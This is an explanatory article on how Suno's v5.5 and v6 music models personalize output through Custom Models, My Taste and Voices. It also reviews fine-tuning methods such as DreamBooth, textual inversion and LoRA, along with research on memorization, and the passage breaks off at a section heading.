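# Custom Models and My Taste: how Suno v5.5 personalizes generated music

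## What Suno is and what changed in March 2026

Suno is an online music generator run by a company of the same name. It uses a text-to-song model, a program trained to turn a written description, and optionally lyrics or audio, into a finished recording, usually with a singer and a full arrangement. The service began as a bot on the chat platform Discord and moved to its own website at the end of 2023. By the spring of 2026, the company counted more than 100 million people who had used it and 2 million paying subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features*.

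On 26 March 2026, Suno released v5.5 of its music model with three features that personalize the music it generates. Custom Models let paying users tune the model on their own songs. My Taste builds a profile of the genres and moods a user favours, and Voices puts the user's own singing voice into generated songs. Suno replaced v5.5 with v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired its earlier models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG* (2026). But Custom Models that users had built on v5.5 moved to v6 automatically, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*.

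### What goes in and what comes out

Most newcomers will start in Simple mode. They type what they want to hear, such as "a rap song about flying dinosaurs" (an example from Suno's help page *Android Create*), and Suno writes the lyrics. Custom mode has one box for lyrics, which users can write themselves, and another, called Styles, for the style prompt, which describes genre, instruments, mood and voice. Users can also give Suno a recording to build a song from, an option listed as Upload Audio in Suno's *Making Music*.

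Pressing the Create button produces two versions of the song and costs 10 credits, Suno's unit of payment. Each version can be up to eight minutes long and is a single audio file with the voice and instruments mixed together.

Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and head, described the steps between prompt and song in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. The interviewer's example was an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models write lyrics around the words "road trip". Shulman admitted that these probably won't be the lyrics the user had in mind, but the user can try again. Suno also expands "'90s hip hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style. The music model then produces sound from the lyrics and cues together.

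It works on the raw sound wave, at 48,000 samples per second. Suno's engineers did not build in a list of notes or instruments. Shulman said that a model told there are twelve tones can never produce a thirteenth, and he cited users who make microtonal music as a benefit of this choice. Whatever the model has learned about music is therefore stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output. Everyone who uses a given version of Suno starts from the same weights, and this shared model is called the base model.

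### Why a shared model drifts toward the average listener

Suno also collects preference data from the two versions it generates for every request. It looks for signs of which one the user preferred and, Music Business Worldwide reported, uses them to find out which elements of a song people are more likely to enjoy. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company feeds this data back into its models through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly scored outputs more likely. In the same conversation, he told his host, "You and I are not going to agree on every song." The two remarks are in some tension, because if people disagree about songs, it is unclear whose preferences the shared model ends up reflecting.

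Suno has not published its training recipe, but Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, set out the usual one. It has two steps. First, researchers train a separate scoring model on pairs of songs in which a listener picked a winner. It gives a song $y$, made for a prompt $x$, a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores until the chance that a listener prefers song $a$ to song $b$ comes out as

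$$p(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Second, they adjust the music model so that it makes high-scoring songs more often, with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from the model they began with. The thing to notice is that $r(x,y)$ has a slot for the prompt and a slot for the song, and no slot for the listener. When two people disagree about a song, the formula treats their disagreement as noise around a single number.

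Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70 listeners in 100 prefer a polished chorus and 30 prefer a rough one, and that the model used to produce each half the time. The scores for the two then differ by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, and the best solution to the second step multiplies the odds of a polished chorus by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the model makes the polished chorus about 97 percent of the time and the rough one only 3 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the output would match the listeners' 70 to 30 split. The amount of narrowing therefore depends on $\beta$, and Suno has not disclosed the value it uses.

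*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), a paper on chatbots, points out that a reward built for an average user may be second-rate for every actual user, not just for a minority. In music, if three equal groups of listeners prefer metal, ambient and bluegrass respectively, and all rank soft rock second, then soft rock is nobody's favourite but still beats each of the other three by two votes to one.

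There is some evidence that a song's quality for the average listener can differ from its fit to one listener. In *PAG-Agent* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used Suno v5 and the open model ACE-Step, 50 people rated generated albums from 1 to 5 for musicality and for how much they liked them. Albums from a prompt based on the listener's favourite songs and background scored about the same for musicality as albums from a generic prompt (4.40 versus 4.30), but much higher for liking (4.76 versus 3.68). The listeners did not know the music was tailored to them. The panel was small, but this is the result one would expect if a well-made song can still be a poor fit for a particular listener.

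Preference training is only one possible source of the pull, because a model also leans toward the music most common in its training data. In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) generated about 73,000 tracks with four commercial systems, including Suno v4, from descriptions based on artists in 79 countries. They measured how close the results came to real recordings by the same artists. All four systems did best on regions such as Northern America and worst on Africa and parts of Asia. When they asked Suno for opera, or for ghazal, a South Asian tradition of sung poetry, the results were closer to real pop than to real opera or ghazal. Mureka, a rival, did worse, drifting toward pop and rock in five of the six hardest genres. The regional pattern seems to come more from a shortage of recordings than from preference training, though the study did not try to separate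 the two, and v4 is now an old model. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno is "very good at country" and at pop, and guessed that more formulaic genres are easier.

The difference matters to anyone trying to overcome the pull with a better prompt. Asking for a rough chorus may be enough if the model can make one but seldom does, but asking for a ghazal will not help much if the model was trained on very few of them. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) tested how much prompts can change the music from three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They generated 10,000 prompts with each of five methods, which ranged from a blank line to sentences with realistic grammar. Each model had its own tendencies, such as keeping to a default range of tempos, failing to leave silences, or using standard band line-ups. They concluded that the choice of model shaped the music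 more than the prompts did. However, they compared families of semi-random prompts for instrumental music only and had no access to Suno's model, so a careful user with a good style prompt may well do better than their result suggests.

### Three places to fit the model to one person

One line of notation covers the options. A text-to-song model draws a song $y$ from a probability distribution,

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid \text{text}, \text{audio}),$$

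where $\theta$ stands for the weights, "text" for the lyrics and the style prompt, and "audio" for any recording that goes in as a reference. To make $y$ more personal, a company can change the weights, the reference audio or the text.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, which alters its weights or adds a few new ones. Custom Models use this method. Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5* explains that a Custom Model is a private version of Suno's model, tuned on at least six tracks uploaded by one paying user, and that it appears in the model menu next to the base model. Custom Models are attractive because the user doesn't need to be able to describe the style. A songwriter may have a way of ending phrases that is present in the recordings but that no genre label captures.

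The other two places don't change the model's weights. They work by conditioning, which means steering a model through the input it receives during generation. With reference audio, that input is sound. Personas, an older Suno feature, save the voice and style of an existing Suno song for reuse in new ones. Voices does something similar with the user's own singing, and Suno calls it an evolution of Personas in *What's New in v5.5*. Choosing a Persona also fills in the style text, according to Suno's *What are Personas?*. A Persona therefore seems to act through both sound and words.

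My Taste personalizes the text prompt. A user types a few styles and clicks the Magic Wand, a button in the Styles box, to get a longer description that reflects the user's "listening and creation habits", according to Suno's *My Taste*. This description goes to the same model that everybody else uses. That limits the method if Keating and colleagues are right about prompts, but the method can still work. Mao and colleagues increased how much people liked the music entirely by rewriting the instructions, without retraining any music model.

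These placements are inferred from Suno's descriptions of the features, since the company has not published their design. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, declined to give specifics when a reporter asked how the v6 models work. For My Taste the inference is fairly safe, because users can watch the text change. For Custom Models it rests on Suno's wording. Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) invited users to "train a personalized version" of the model, and Suno's *What's new in v6?* uses the phrase "Fine-tune v6 on your own tracks". Engineers would use these words for a change to the weights, but a service that condensed six songs into a short summary and fed it to an unchanged base model would look much the same in the interface. Voices is the least certain case, since Suno could equally well train a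 small set of extra weights for each singer.

### The release of 26 March 2026

*Suno v5.5* (Shulman, 2026), a post on the company's website, announced the new version. It presented Voices first, as the feature users had requested most often. Voices and Custom Models went to subscribers on the two paid plans, Pro and Premier, with a limit of three custom models each. My Taste went to everyone, including people on the free plan.

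The post presents v5.5 as a model that "fully reflects the person making it". The Decoder's *Suno 5.5 lets users sing their own AI-generated songs* similarly describes the three features as a move away from generic output. "Fully" is a strong claim for these features. Custom Models reflect the songs a person has already made, while My Taste reflects what that person tends to play and request. The two can differ, since many musicians listen to music they would never write. Suno has kept them separate, so a user can have one without the other.

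Shulman also gave a commercial reason for the timing. He said voice fidelity, personalized sound and custom models would "lay the foundation" for models that Suno planned to launch with the music industry later in the year.

The only claims about how v5.5 sounds come from Suno. Shulman called it "our best and most expressive model yet", and Suno promised "richer arrangements, sharper vocals, and more dynamic sound across every genre". Neither text includes a listening test or any other supporting measurement. Suno does run listening tests internally, but Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the results may not correlate well with how much users like a model after its release. He said testers may prefer a new model to the old one by 10 or 15 percent.

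## Building a Custom Model from your own songs

Building a Custom Model requires only a paid Suno plan, six songs the user owns and a few minutes' wait. The hard part is deciding which songs to upload, and Suno's instructions offer almost no help with that.

### From upload to finished model

Users start by choosing Create Custom Model from the model menu on the Create page. They then add at least six songs, either one at a time or in a batch with Bulk Upload, and press Create Custom Model again. Suno estimates that the model will be ready in about two to five minutes. Users can then select it for any new song, entering lyrics and style prompts in the usual boxes.

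Screenshots in Sonilo's *Suno v5.5 Custom Models*, a how-to article on a company blog, show that the user names the model before training starts and then sees a message that it is "cooking". Uploading eight songs took Sonilo's tester about five minutes. The article says training takes from a few minutes to an hour, depending on the number of files and how busy Suno's servers are. It doesn't give the training time for either of the two models the tester built, so the one-hour figure may be a guess.

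The steps stayed much the same when v6 arrived. In September 2026 the newsletter Roo Knows, whose author sells Suno prompt packs, reported that the builder was at the top of the v6 model menu, labeled Beta, that it still required at least six songs, and that each model cost 100 credits. Suno now builds new Custom Models on v6, though the newsletter's author had wondered whether they still ran on v5.5. Songs made with a v5.5 Custom Model still play, but Suno uses v6 for any new version of them, so people who liked how their old model sounded can't go back to it.

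Suno has not explained how it moved existing Custom Models to a new base model. Extra weights trained for one base model rarely work on another, so the company probably retrained them on songs it had stored.

### Sharing a model

Each account can hold three Custom Models. At launch, these were private and could not be shared between users, according to Suno's help page. Premier subscribers can now share their models with collaborators, according to Suno's *What's New*.

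The *Suno Guide*, an unofficial reference last updated on 2 December 2026, dates the change to 15 October and lists the conditions. A model's owner can invite up to 10 people, including pending invitations. Collaborators can make songs with the model using their own credits, and they keep those songs. They can't listen to the songs the model was trained on, and they can't edit the model, delete it or pass it on. If the owner deletes the model or stops paying for Premier, collaborators lose access too.

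Suno announced the sharing feature with the phrase "Now, with 2x the inputs" but didn't explain it. This probably means that users can now train a model on twice as many songs as before. If so, there must already have been a maximum, although Suno's v5.5 help page gives only the minimum and Sonilo found no upper limit in the documentation.

### What Suno's instructions leave unclear

Six songs may be well short of what Suno recommends. In Sonilo's article, the caption to a screenshot of the naming screen includes a recommendation to upload "twenty-four or more songs" for the best results. The main text omits this number and describes six songs as enough to start. The caption describes Suno's screen, so the recommendation probably appeared there in v5.5. But the caption is weak evidence, and Suno may have changed the number when it doubled the inputs.

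It is also unclear whether users can change a model after building it. Feld (2026), in *Suno Custom Models Review*, written for the music-production site Dubspot, reports that they can't add songs or give some songs more weight than others, and have to delete the model and build a new one. Sonilo suggests adjusting the set of songs if the results disappoint, which could mean either editing the model or rebuilding it. Collaborators can't edit a shared model, which suggests that its owner can edit something, though perhaps only the name. It seems safest to assume that using new songs requires building a new model, and to keep the original files. Anyone who already has three models would have to delete one before trying a different set of songs, and might be unable to compare the old version with the new.

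Suno's pages differ on which songs qualify. In *What's New in v5.5*, Suno invites users to upload "your own tracks made outside of Suno". Shulman's launch post uses the looser phrases "music that you've created" and "original catalog", and the instructions for building a model require only that users own the rights. A songwriter who has made songs in Suno could reasonably read the looser wording as allowing those songs.

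One user's experience suggests that Suno did not enforce the stricter wording. Josh Gilliland, who hosts the podcast *AI Music Revolution*, said in the episode *Suno v5.5 — What We Actually Found* (2026) that he had built three Custom Models, one for his own band and two for his "AI bands". He didn't say which program had generated the AI bands' songs, but his podcast and guides are largely about Suno. If the songs came from Suno, the upload system accepted them. They still would not be the best material, because a model has less to learn from recordings that already sound like its own output.

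### What carries over, and what doesn't

Gilliland's episode is also the most detailed account of what a Custom Model learns. He tested v5.5 for several days in the week of its release and concluded that the models pick up "musical identity, not vocal identity". Musical identity here means how a user arranges songs, which instruments and textures recur, where the energy rises and falls, and how they handle a genre. A Custom Model used alone gave him a consistent band with a different singer almost every time, so he recommends pairing it with a Persona.

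Sonilo partly disagrees, listing "vocal tone" among the patterns a model learns, along with tempo, instruments and mixing style. But this comes from a general explanation of the feature, and the tester never reports hearing the same singer twice. Both accounts could be right if a model learns that an artist's songs tend to have a low, breathy voice without copying any particular person's voice. Suno also has a reason to keep individual voices out of Custom Models. Users of Voices must prove that a voice is theirs by speaking a random phrase, and a Custom Model that copied the singer from six uploaded recordings would let people skip that check. Suno has not said whether it does anything to prevent this.

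Lyric writing doesn't seem to carry over either. Feld reports that songwriters and band-oriented producers found that Custom Models captured texture and arrangement well but flattened whatever depended on the words or the vocal performance. He doesn't name these people or link to their songs, but the point about lyrics makes sense, because Suno's lyrics come from separate language models, which tuning the music model wouldn't change. Users can write their own lyrics instead. Since July 2026 they can also save examples of their lyrics as a "lyricist", which helps write new ones in a similar style.

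According to Feld, beatmakers and electronic producers were happier. He says their models reproduced small details such as the length of a reverb tail, dry kick drums, and bridges where the drums drop to half speed. Feld doesn't attribute these reports to anyone, but if they are accurate, they are the best argument for the feature, because such details are tedious to spell out in a style prompt.

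### How good the tests are

Gilliland described his conclusions but gave no measurements. He didn't say how many songs he generated, play listeners the results of the same prompt on different models, or mention any blind listening test. He also has a commercial interest, since the episode promotes his company's paid guide to v5.5, which he said would contain "real testing data".

His best-known finding is that 15 songs that all sound like the same artist will do better than 30 that include experiments and half-finished ideas. But the two sets differ in how many songs they have, how similar the songs are and how finished they are. The larger set might have done worse because of its rough drafts rather than its variety. A cleaner test would compare 15 similar, finished songs with the same 15 plus 15 equally finished songs in other styles.

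It is also unclear how he ran the comparison. An account could hold three models, and he said his three were for three different acts. To compare a small set with a large one for the same act, he would have needed two models for that act, so he must have deleted and rebuilt some models, used a second account, or compared one act with another. Comparing different acts would tell us very little, since some may be easier for Suno to imitate.

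Much of Feld's review probably comes from the podcast, so it should not count as separate evidence that Gilliland was right. The review lists the same four traits in the same order (arrangement, instruments, energy, genre) and, like Gilliland, compares each uploaded song to a vote. It also repeats the warning about 30 mixed songs, the advice to add a Persona and the suggestion for getting past a mistaken copyright block. Feld promises a test in the introduction but describes no model of his own.

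Sonilo's tester generated 12 songs from one model and found that eight sounded "on-brand" and four didn't. In a smaller trial based on eight tracks from an old project, three of four new songs could have belonged to the original set. The tester also made three trial songs with the first model and liked two. The article gives the number of uploaded songs as six in one place and eight in others, and it doesn't make clear whether these trials overlap.

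Taken at face value, a success rate of two in three is useful. With two songs per press of Create, and if the results are independent, the chance of at least one good match is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{8}{9},$$

or about 89 percent. But 12 songs are very few. Eight successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 86 percent, and at the bottom of that range the chance of a good match per press falls to about 63 percent. One person did all the judging, knowing that the songs came from a model trained on their own music.

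A bigger gap is that Sonilo's tester didn't report how many songs would have passed if the ordinary v5.5 model had made them from a well-written style prompt. If seven out of 12 would have passed, the Custom Model added almost nothing. Gilliland, Feld and Suno don't give this comparison either. The testers' reports make it likely that the feature has an audible effect, but they don't show how much it improves on a good prompt. The reports also all concern v5.5, and Suno may have changed the behaviour of Custom Models when it moved them to v6.

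### Choosing the songs

Everyone who gives advice on choosing songs for a Custom Model agrees that they should resemble one another. The *Suno Guide* suggests limiting each model to one style, such as indie folk or full orchestral music, because mixed genres make the learning "noisy". Its author has made thousands of songs with v5.5 and earlier models but reports no experiment with Custom Models, so this advice is an opinion based on general experience with Suno. Sonilo also recommends songs that sound as if they belong together, and Feld suggests using 10 to 15 of them.

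The advice to choose songs with a consistent style is plausible, though it hasn't been well tested. Six or 12 songs are a tiny sample, and there is no obvious way to tell from them which features the user cares about. Brushed drums and a slow build stand out as part of the style if every song has them, but may look accidental if only half do.

Feld warns that a model built from rough home recordings will produce songs that sound like them, which is fine for someone who wants that sound. He thinks mixing finished masters with demos is worse, because the model will average them. Sonilo advises uploading WAV files or high-quality MP3s. Having one or two spare songs also helps, because Suno's copyright screening can block a song the user owns, as happened to Gilliland. He suggests trying an instrumental version or another take when this happens.

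Gilliland's finding is consistent with the caption about 24 songs. He compared similar songs with mixed ones, and 24 similar songs may well be better than 15. But few people have that many similar songs, and his finding is a reason not to add dissimilar ones just to reach 24.

Suppose a songwriter on the Pro plan has 12 finished recordings. Eight are folk songs for voice and acoustic guitar, and four are electronic tracks with synthesizers and programmed drums. She would like one model for each style, but four tracks are too few for a model. She could reach the minimum by adding two of the folk songs, but a third of the tracks in her electronic model would then be folk. That model would be as mixed as one built from all 12 songs, a third of which are electronic. She could instead add instrumental versions of two of the electronic tracks, if Suno accepts them as separate songs. This would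 keep the style pure, but the model would still be based on only four pieces of music.

Suno would let her build one model from all 12, but the result is hard to predict. The model might blend the styles, so that her folk songs have drum machines, or it might learn both and let her choose between them with the style prompt. Gilliland's advice suggests it would blend them, but he doesn't describe a mixed model's output in detail.

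She should probably build a folk model from the eight songs now and use the ordinary v6 model, with a detailed style prompt, for electronic music. Once she has finished two more electronic tracks, she can build a second model from all six. She should make the two new tracks outside Suno, in case the company enforces its stricter wording. This would leave one of her three model slots free for experiments.

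The answer would be different if her two styles were more alike than their labels suggest. The electronic tracks might share the guitar songs' picked patterns, sparse verses and late drum entries, with synthesizers in place of guitars. Testers say a Custom Model picks up these habits, so 12 examples should be better than eight. She could decide by asking whether all 12 songs would fit on the same album.

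She could also find out by listening. She would build an eight-song model and a 12-song model, then give the same lyrics and folk style prompt to both and to ordinary v6. Pressing Create five times for each of the three would produce 30 songs and use 150 credits, on top of the fee for building the models. She would not use the Magic Wand, and she would set the Variety slider to 0 where it appears, because Suno uses that slider to alter style prompts. A friend could then play the songs in random order while she marks the ones she would be happy to call her own.

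With ten songs from each model, a result of nine against three would suggest a real difference, but six against five would not. The songs from ordinary v6 matter most, because if she picks as many of those as of the others, she can save her credits and keep using the style prompt.

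## How a music model learns a style from a few songs

Custom Models let users "tune" Suno's model to their own music, in Shulman's words, but the company has not said how the tuning works. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares about a hundred music systems and lists Suno's design as undisclosed for every version from v3 to v6.

Several published methods could turn six songs into a personal model. Most were first developed for image models, so that people could generate pictures of a specific subject, such as their own dog. The methods differ mainly in which parameters they change, which affects how much a model can learn, how it fails and how much data a company must store for each user.

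### The exercise behind every method

Each method repeats the exercise that trained the model in the first place, this time with the user's songs. Many music generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The training program takes a song in compressed form, $z$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to produce $z_t$, and has the model estimate that noise. The error is

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

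where $\theta$ again stands for the weights, $t$ for the amount of noise and $c$ for the song's text description, converted into numbers. The program then shifts some numbers slightly to reduce the error and moves on to another excerpt. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and arrive at something that resembles the training songs.

Other generators represent music as a sequence of tokens, each a code for a short slice of sound, and learn to predict the next token. They use a different error formula, but the methods below work with both designs, so Suno could use any of them.

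### Full fine-tuning and DreamBooth

Full fine-tuning lets the program change every weight, which gives the model the most freedom to learn. But six songs are perhaps 20 minutes of audio, and a music model has billions of weights, so it can easily store the recordings themselves instead of the style they share.

Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage. The weights of the open model ACE-Step 1.5 take up about 4.7 gigabytes, according to its project page. A service that fully fine-tuned a model of that size would have to store another 4.7 gigabytes for every Custom Model, or about 14 for a user with three. Suno has not disclosed how large its own model is.

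DreamBooth is a form of fine-tuning designed for a handful of examples. The user's recordings get a label made of a rare or meaningless word and an ordinary noun, such as "xqz guitar". The noun connects the recordings to what the model already knows about guitars, and the odd word picks out this particular one. The original method also trains on ordinary guitar recordings at the same time, so the total error becomes

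$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{user's clips, "xqz guitar"}) + \lambda\, L(\text{other clips, "guitar"}).$$

The second term keeps "guitar" from coming to mean the user's guitar, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that term. DreamBooth reproduces its subject faithfully but needs more training than lighter methods and can overfit, according to *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier* (2025), a paper on image models. A model overfits when it matches the examples so closely that it does worse on anything else.

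### Textual inversion

Textual inversion leaves all the weights alone and gives the model a new word. A text-to-song model converts each word of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The training program invents a word, $S_*$, and searches for the vector $v$ that best helps the unchanged model reproduce the user's clips:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, v)\big].$$

The user can then ask for "a waltz in the style of $S_*$". Each vector takes up a few kilobytes. Because the method doesn't change the model itself, it can't damage the model or teach it new sounds. It can only find the point in the model's existing range closest to the user's songs, so someone whose music resembles nothing in the training data would gain little.

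Rouard, Adi and colleagues (2024) tried this with MusicGen, a token-based model, in *Audio Conditioning for Music Generation via Discrete Bottleneck Features*. They started with the vector for "music", cut one song into random chunks, and adjusted the vector over a few hundred steps. On average, listeners rated the results 78 for quality and 62 for similarity to the source.

They compared this with a style encoder, a component that turns a few seconds of audio into numbers the music model can use. The encoder scored 83 for quality and 72 for similarity. The researchers had to train it once, together with a music model, but it needs no further training for a new user's song. An encoder like this could replace a Custom Model.

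### LoRA adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a compromise between changing everything and changing nothing. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, or adapter, that sits on top of them. A model's weights come in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Suppose $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which makes 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they have $2 \times 2{,}048 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ numbers, about 1.6 percent of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a 4.7-gigabyte model would need roughly 75 megabytes.

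The rank also limits what the correction can do. At each point in the calculation, $A$ reduces 2,048 numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 2,048, so the correction can respond to at most 16 patterns per matrix. This gives some protection against memorizing whole recordings but doesn't guarantee it, because an adapter for 200 such matrices would still contain about 13 million numbers.

People who train an adapter choose its rank and which matrices to adapt. The adapter *acestep vocals lora*, which improves unaccompanied singing in ACE-Step 1.5, has rank 128 and changes only the attention matrices, which relate each moment of a song to other moments and to the text. For the 2,048-square matrix above, rank 128 would mean training 524,288 numbers, or 12.5 percent of the number in the full matrix. The adapter has no special word to switch it on, so it affects everything the model produces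 while it is loaded.

Engineers can use LoRA and DreamBooth together because LoRA determines which numbers change during training, while DreamBooth covers how to label the examples and what other data to train on. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. After full fine-tuning, engineers can restore it only if they kept a copy.

### Two early experiments with short clips

Plitsis, Kouzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Personalization Methods in Text to Music Generation*, were the first to apply DreamBooth and textual inversion to a text-to-music model. They used AudioLDM, an early diffusion model, and collected five ten-second clips for each of 32 musical "concepts", including drum patterns, solo instruments and ensemble pieces from many cultures. They trained the model on each concept with both methods, then generated 2,560 clips from 20 prompts that changed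 the genre, the accompaniment or the recording conditions.

The researchers measured likeness and prompt match with CLAP, a program that converts sounds and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. Likeness is how close the generated clips are to the training clips, and prompt match is how well the generated clips follow the rest of the prompt. Higher scores are better for both.

| Training clips | DreamBooth likeness | DreamBooth prompt match | Textual inversion likeness | Textual inversion prompt match |
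|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| With background noise added | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

By CLAP scores, the two methods were about equal on likeness, but DreamBooth was better at following prompts. In a listening test with 34 people, 58 percent of answers favoured DreamBooth as the better match to a reference recording, and 24 percent favoured textual inversion. On following prompts, DreamBooth led by only 37 percent to 31, and in 24 percent of answers people thought neither clip matched. CLAP scores evidently don't capture something that listeners could hear, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

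Rhythm was easier to learn than melody or harmony. DreamBooth matched the tempo of the training clips to within five beats per minute, but textual inversion did not. Both methods could reproduce a major or minor mode to some extent, but not the specific key.

In the second study, *PAGURI* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2024), musicians did the training themselves. The 24 participants, most of them master's students in music and acoustic engineering, each had about an hour with AudioLDM2, the successor to AudioLDM. They could type prompts, upload up to five audio files, and tune the model with DreamBooth for three to 15 minutes. They made 1,148 audio files and tuned a model 38 times, using short recordings such as guitar riffs, single bass or synthesizer sounds, and eight-to-ten-second clips of beats or songs.

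Most participants liked having a model of their own, and several thought its rhythm was the best part. One found the tuned model's harmony "very dissonant" but its percussion good. These responses fit the results from Plitsis and colleagues, but they are only partly independent evidence because Ronchini and colleagues used the Plitsis group's version of DreamBooth.

One participant said tuning greatly improved one genre but "lowers the average quality when generating music from completely different genres". Another noticed the same loss but didn't mind, since the original model was still available. A third tuned one model in turn on bass, drums and a synthesizer, hoping to hear all three together. The model could play each alone, but when they were combined, one always dominated, usually the one it had been tuned on most recently. These reports come from people who knew which model they were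 using, and the researchers did not measure the loss.

Both experiments are old and used models far weaker than Suno's. AudioLDM worked in ten-second clips and could not sing lyrics. A stronger base model probably needs to learn less from the user's songs, because it can already produce the sound of a dry snare or a picked guitar. The failure to reproduce a key may also have come from AudioLDM's weakness with harmony. The methods can learn something from less than a minute of audio, but the scores are a poor guide to how well Suno does it.

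### Adapters for whole songs

Newer models generate complete songs with vocals, and the best-documented case of tuning one on a few songs is ACE-Step 1.5. In *ACE-Step 1.5*, Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) announced that users could train a LoRA adapter "from just a few songs to capture their own style". They tested the base model thoroughly, with automatic scores and blind comparisons in which it ranked between Suno v4.5 and v5, but they did not test any adapter. They also wrote that a useful music generator should keep "a consistent sonic identity" across songs, but gave no results for this.

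The ACE-Step tutorial uses a 13-track album as its example and trains for 500 epochs, or passes through the whole album. As rough starting points, it suggests about 800 epochs for 10 to 20 songs and 500 for about 100 songs, so the model processes each song more often when there are fewer of them.

Users must also supply accurate lyrics for each track and can add a description, the tempo and the key. These labels help the program separate the style from the details of a particular song. If a label gives a song's tempo as 190 beats per minute, the adapter is less likely to learn to make every song that fast. In its instructions, Suno asks only for the songs. If it trains this way, its software presumably writes the labels, and users couldn't see any mistakes in them.

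Training a LoRA on eight songs takes an hour on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, according to the project page. The tutorial recommends LoKr, a newer kind of adapter that can cut an hour of training to around five minutes. LoKr builds its correction by multiplying every number in one small matrix by the whole of another. This way, a 32-by-32 matrix and a 64-by-64 matrix can cover all 2,048 rows and columns with 5,120 numbers. ACE-Step doesn't compare how the two kinds of adapter sound.

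There is little published evidence on quality. Modrzejewski and colleagues reviewed several ways to add control to a music model, including adapters and full fine-tuning, and found that nobody had compared them under the same test conditions. The claim that a few songs are enough for a modern song model rests mainly on statements from people who build such models. It is plausible because weaker models could learn from five short clips, but no one has measured how much a song model improves.

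### Copying the training songs

Tuning fails most seriously when the model reproduces the user's songs instead of generating new ones in the same style. One participant in Ronchini and colleagues' study complained that a riff generated after tuning was "too similar to that of the input data". For someone tuning on their own catalogue, this mostly wastes credits, but it raises legal questions if any of the songs belong to someone else.

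The clearest measurements of copying in audio come from Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023), in *Generation or Replication*. They studied TANGO, a diffusion model for general sounds such as sneezes and crowd noise. They trained one version on 1,000 clips and another on 5,000, and compared these with the standard version, trained on about 45,000. They then generated sounds from the training captions, used a program to find each sound's closest match in the training set, and listened to the most suspicious pairs.

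With 1,000 clips, more than 90 percent of the outputs were near-identical copies. With 5,000, the researchers confirmed at least 57 copies, or about 1 percent. With the full set, they found roughly five to ten copies per 10,000.

A model tuned on six songs wouldn't necessarily copy even more, because it has already been trained on millions of songs, while TANGO's sound-generating part learned from these clips alone. The experiment also changed both the number of clips and how often each one was repeated. All three versions trained for up to 62,200 steps, so each clip in the smallest set came up about 45 times as often as in the full set. This repetition may have caused much of the copying. If so, Suno could limit copying by stopping the training early, though the likeness would be weaker.

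*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that image-model adapters (LoRAs) trained on a few pictures can memorize content from them and reproduce it in ordinary use. The risk is greatest when people share adapters, since the recipients have never seen the training pictures. Collaborators on a shared Custom Model likewise haven't heard the training songs, so they can't easily recognize a copied chorus.

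*T-LoRA* (2025), another study of images, found that an adapter trained on one picture overfits mainly in the early, noisiest steps of generation, which settle the broad layout before the details. To counter this, it gives the adapter a lower rank in those steps. If music behaves similarly, a badly tuned model might copy a song's structure, such as where the chorus falls or when the drums enter, before it copied any exact sounds, though nobody appears to have checked this.

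Copying is hard to measure in music because a good imitation should be close to the original. Rouard and colleagues used two scores. For the first, they listed the recordings in a large collection that were nearest to the source clip and those nearest to the generated music, then counted how many appeared on both lists. A high share means the styles are alike. For the second, they checked whether the generated music was closer to the source than any recording in the collection was, which suggests copying.

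The style encoder came closer in style than textual inversion (0.23 against 0.20 on the first measure) and copied less often (0.12 against 0.14 on the second). It did so only because the researchers restricted how much information it passed on. Without the restriction, the model played the clip back. Copying is therefore a danger even for methods that do no training on the user's songs.

A fair test for copying also needs a baseline, because songs in the same style overlap anyway. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) used LoRA to adapt a language model that writes music in text notation, and checked whether its output overlapped heavily with the training tunes. On one task, adding chords, 14.5 percent of outputs crossed the threshold for heavy overlap, but so did 15.6 percent of real tunes kept out of the training. The study found no systematic rise in copying,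 though it examined only written notes, not voices or sounds.

A company can also take steps against copying after training. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a way to steer an audio model away from memorized clips while it generates. Suno has not said whether it does this or screens the output of Custom Models in some other way.

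### Losing general ability

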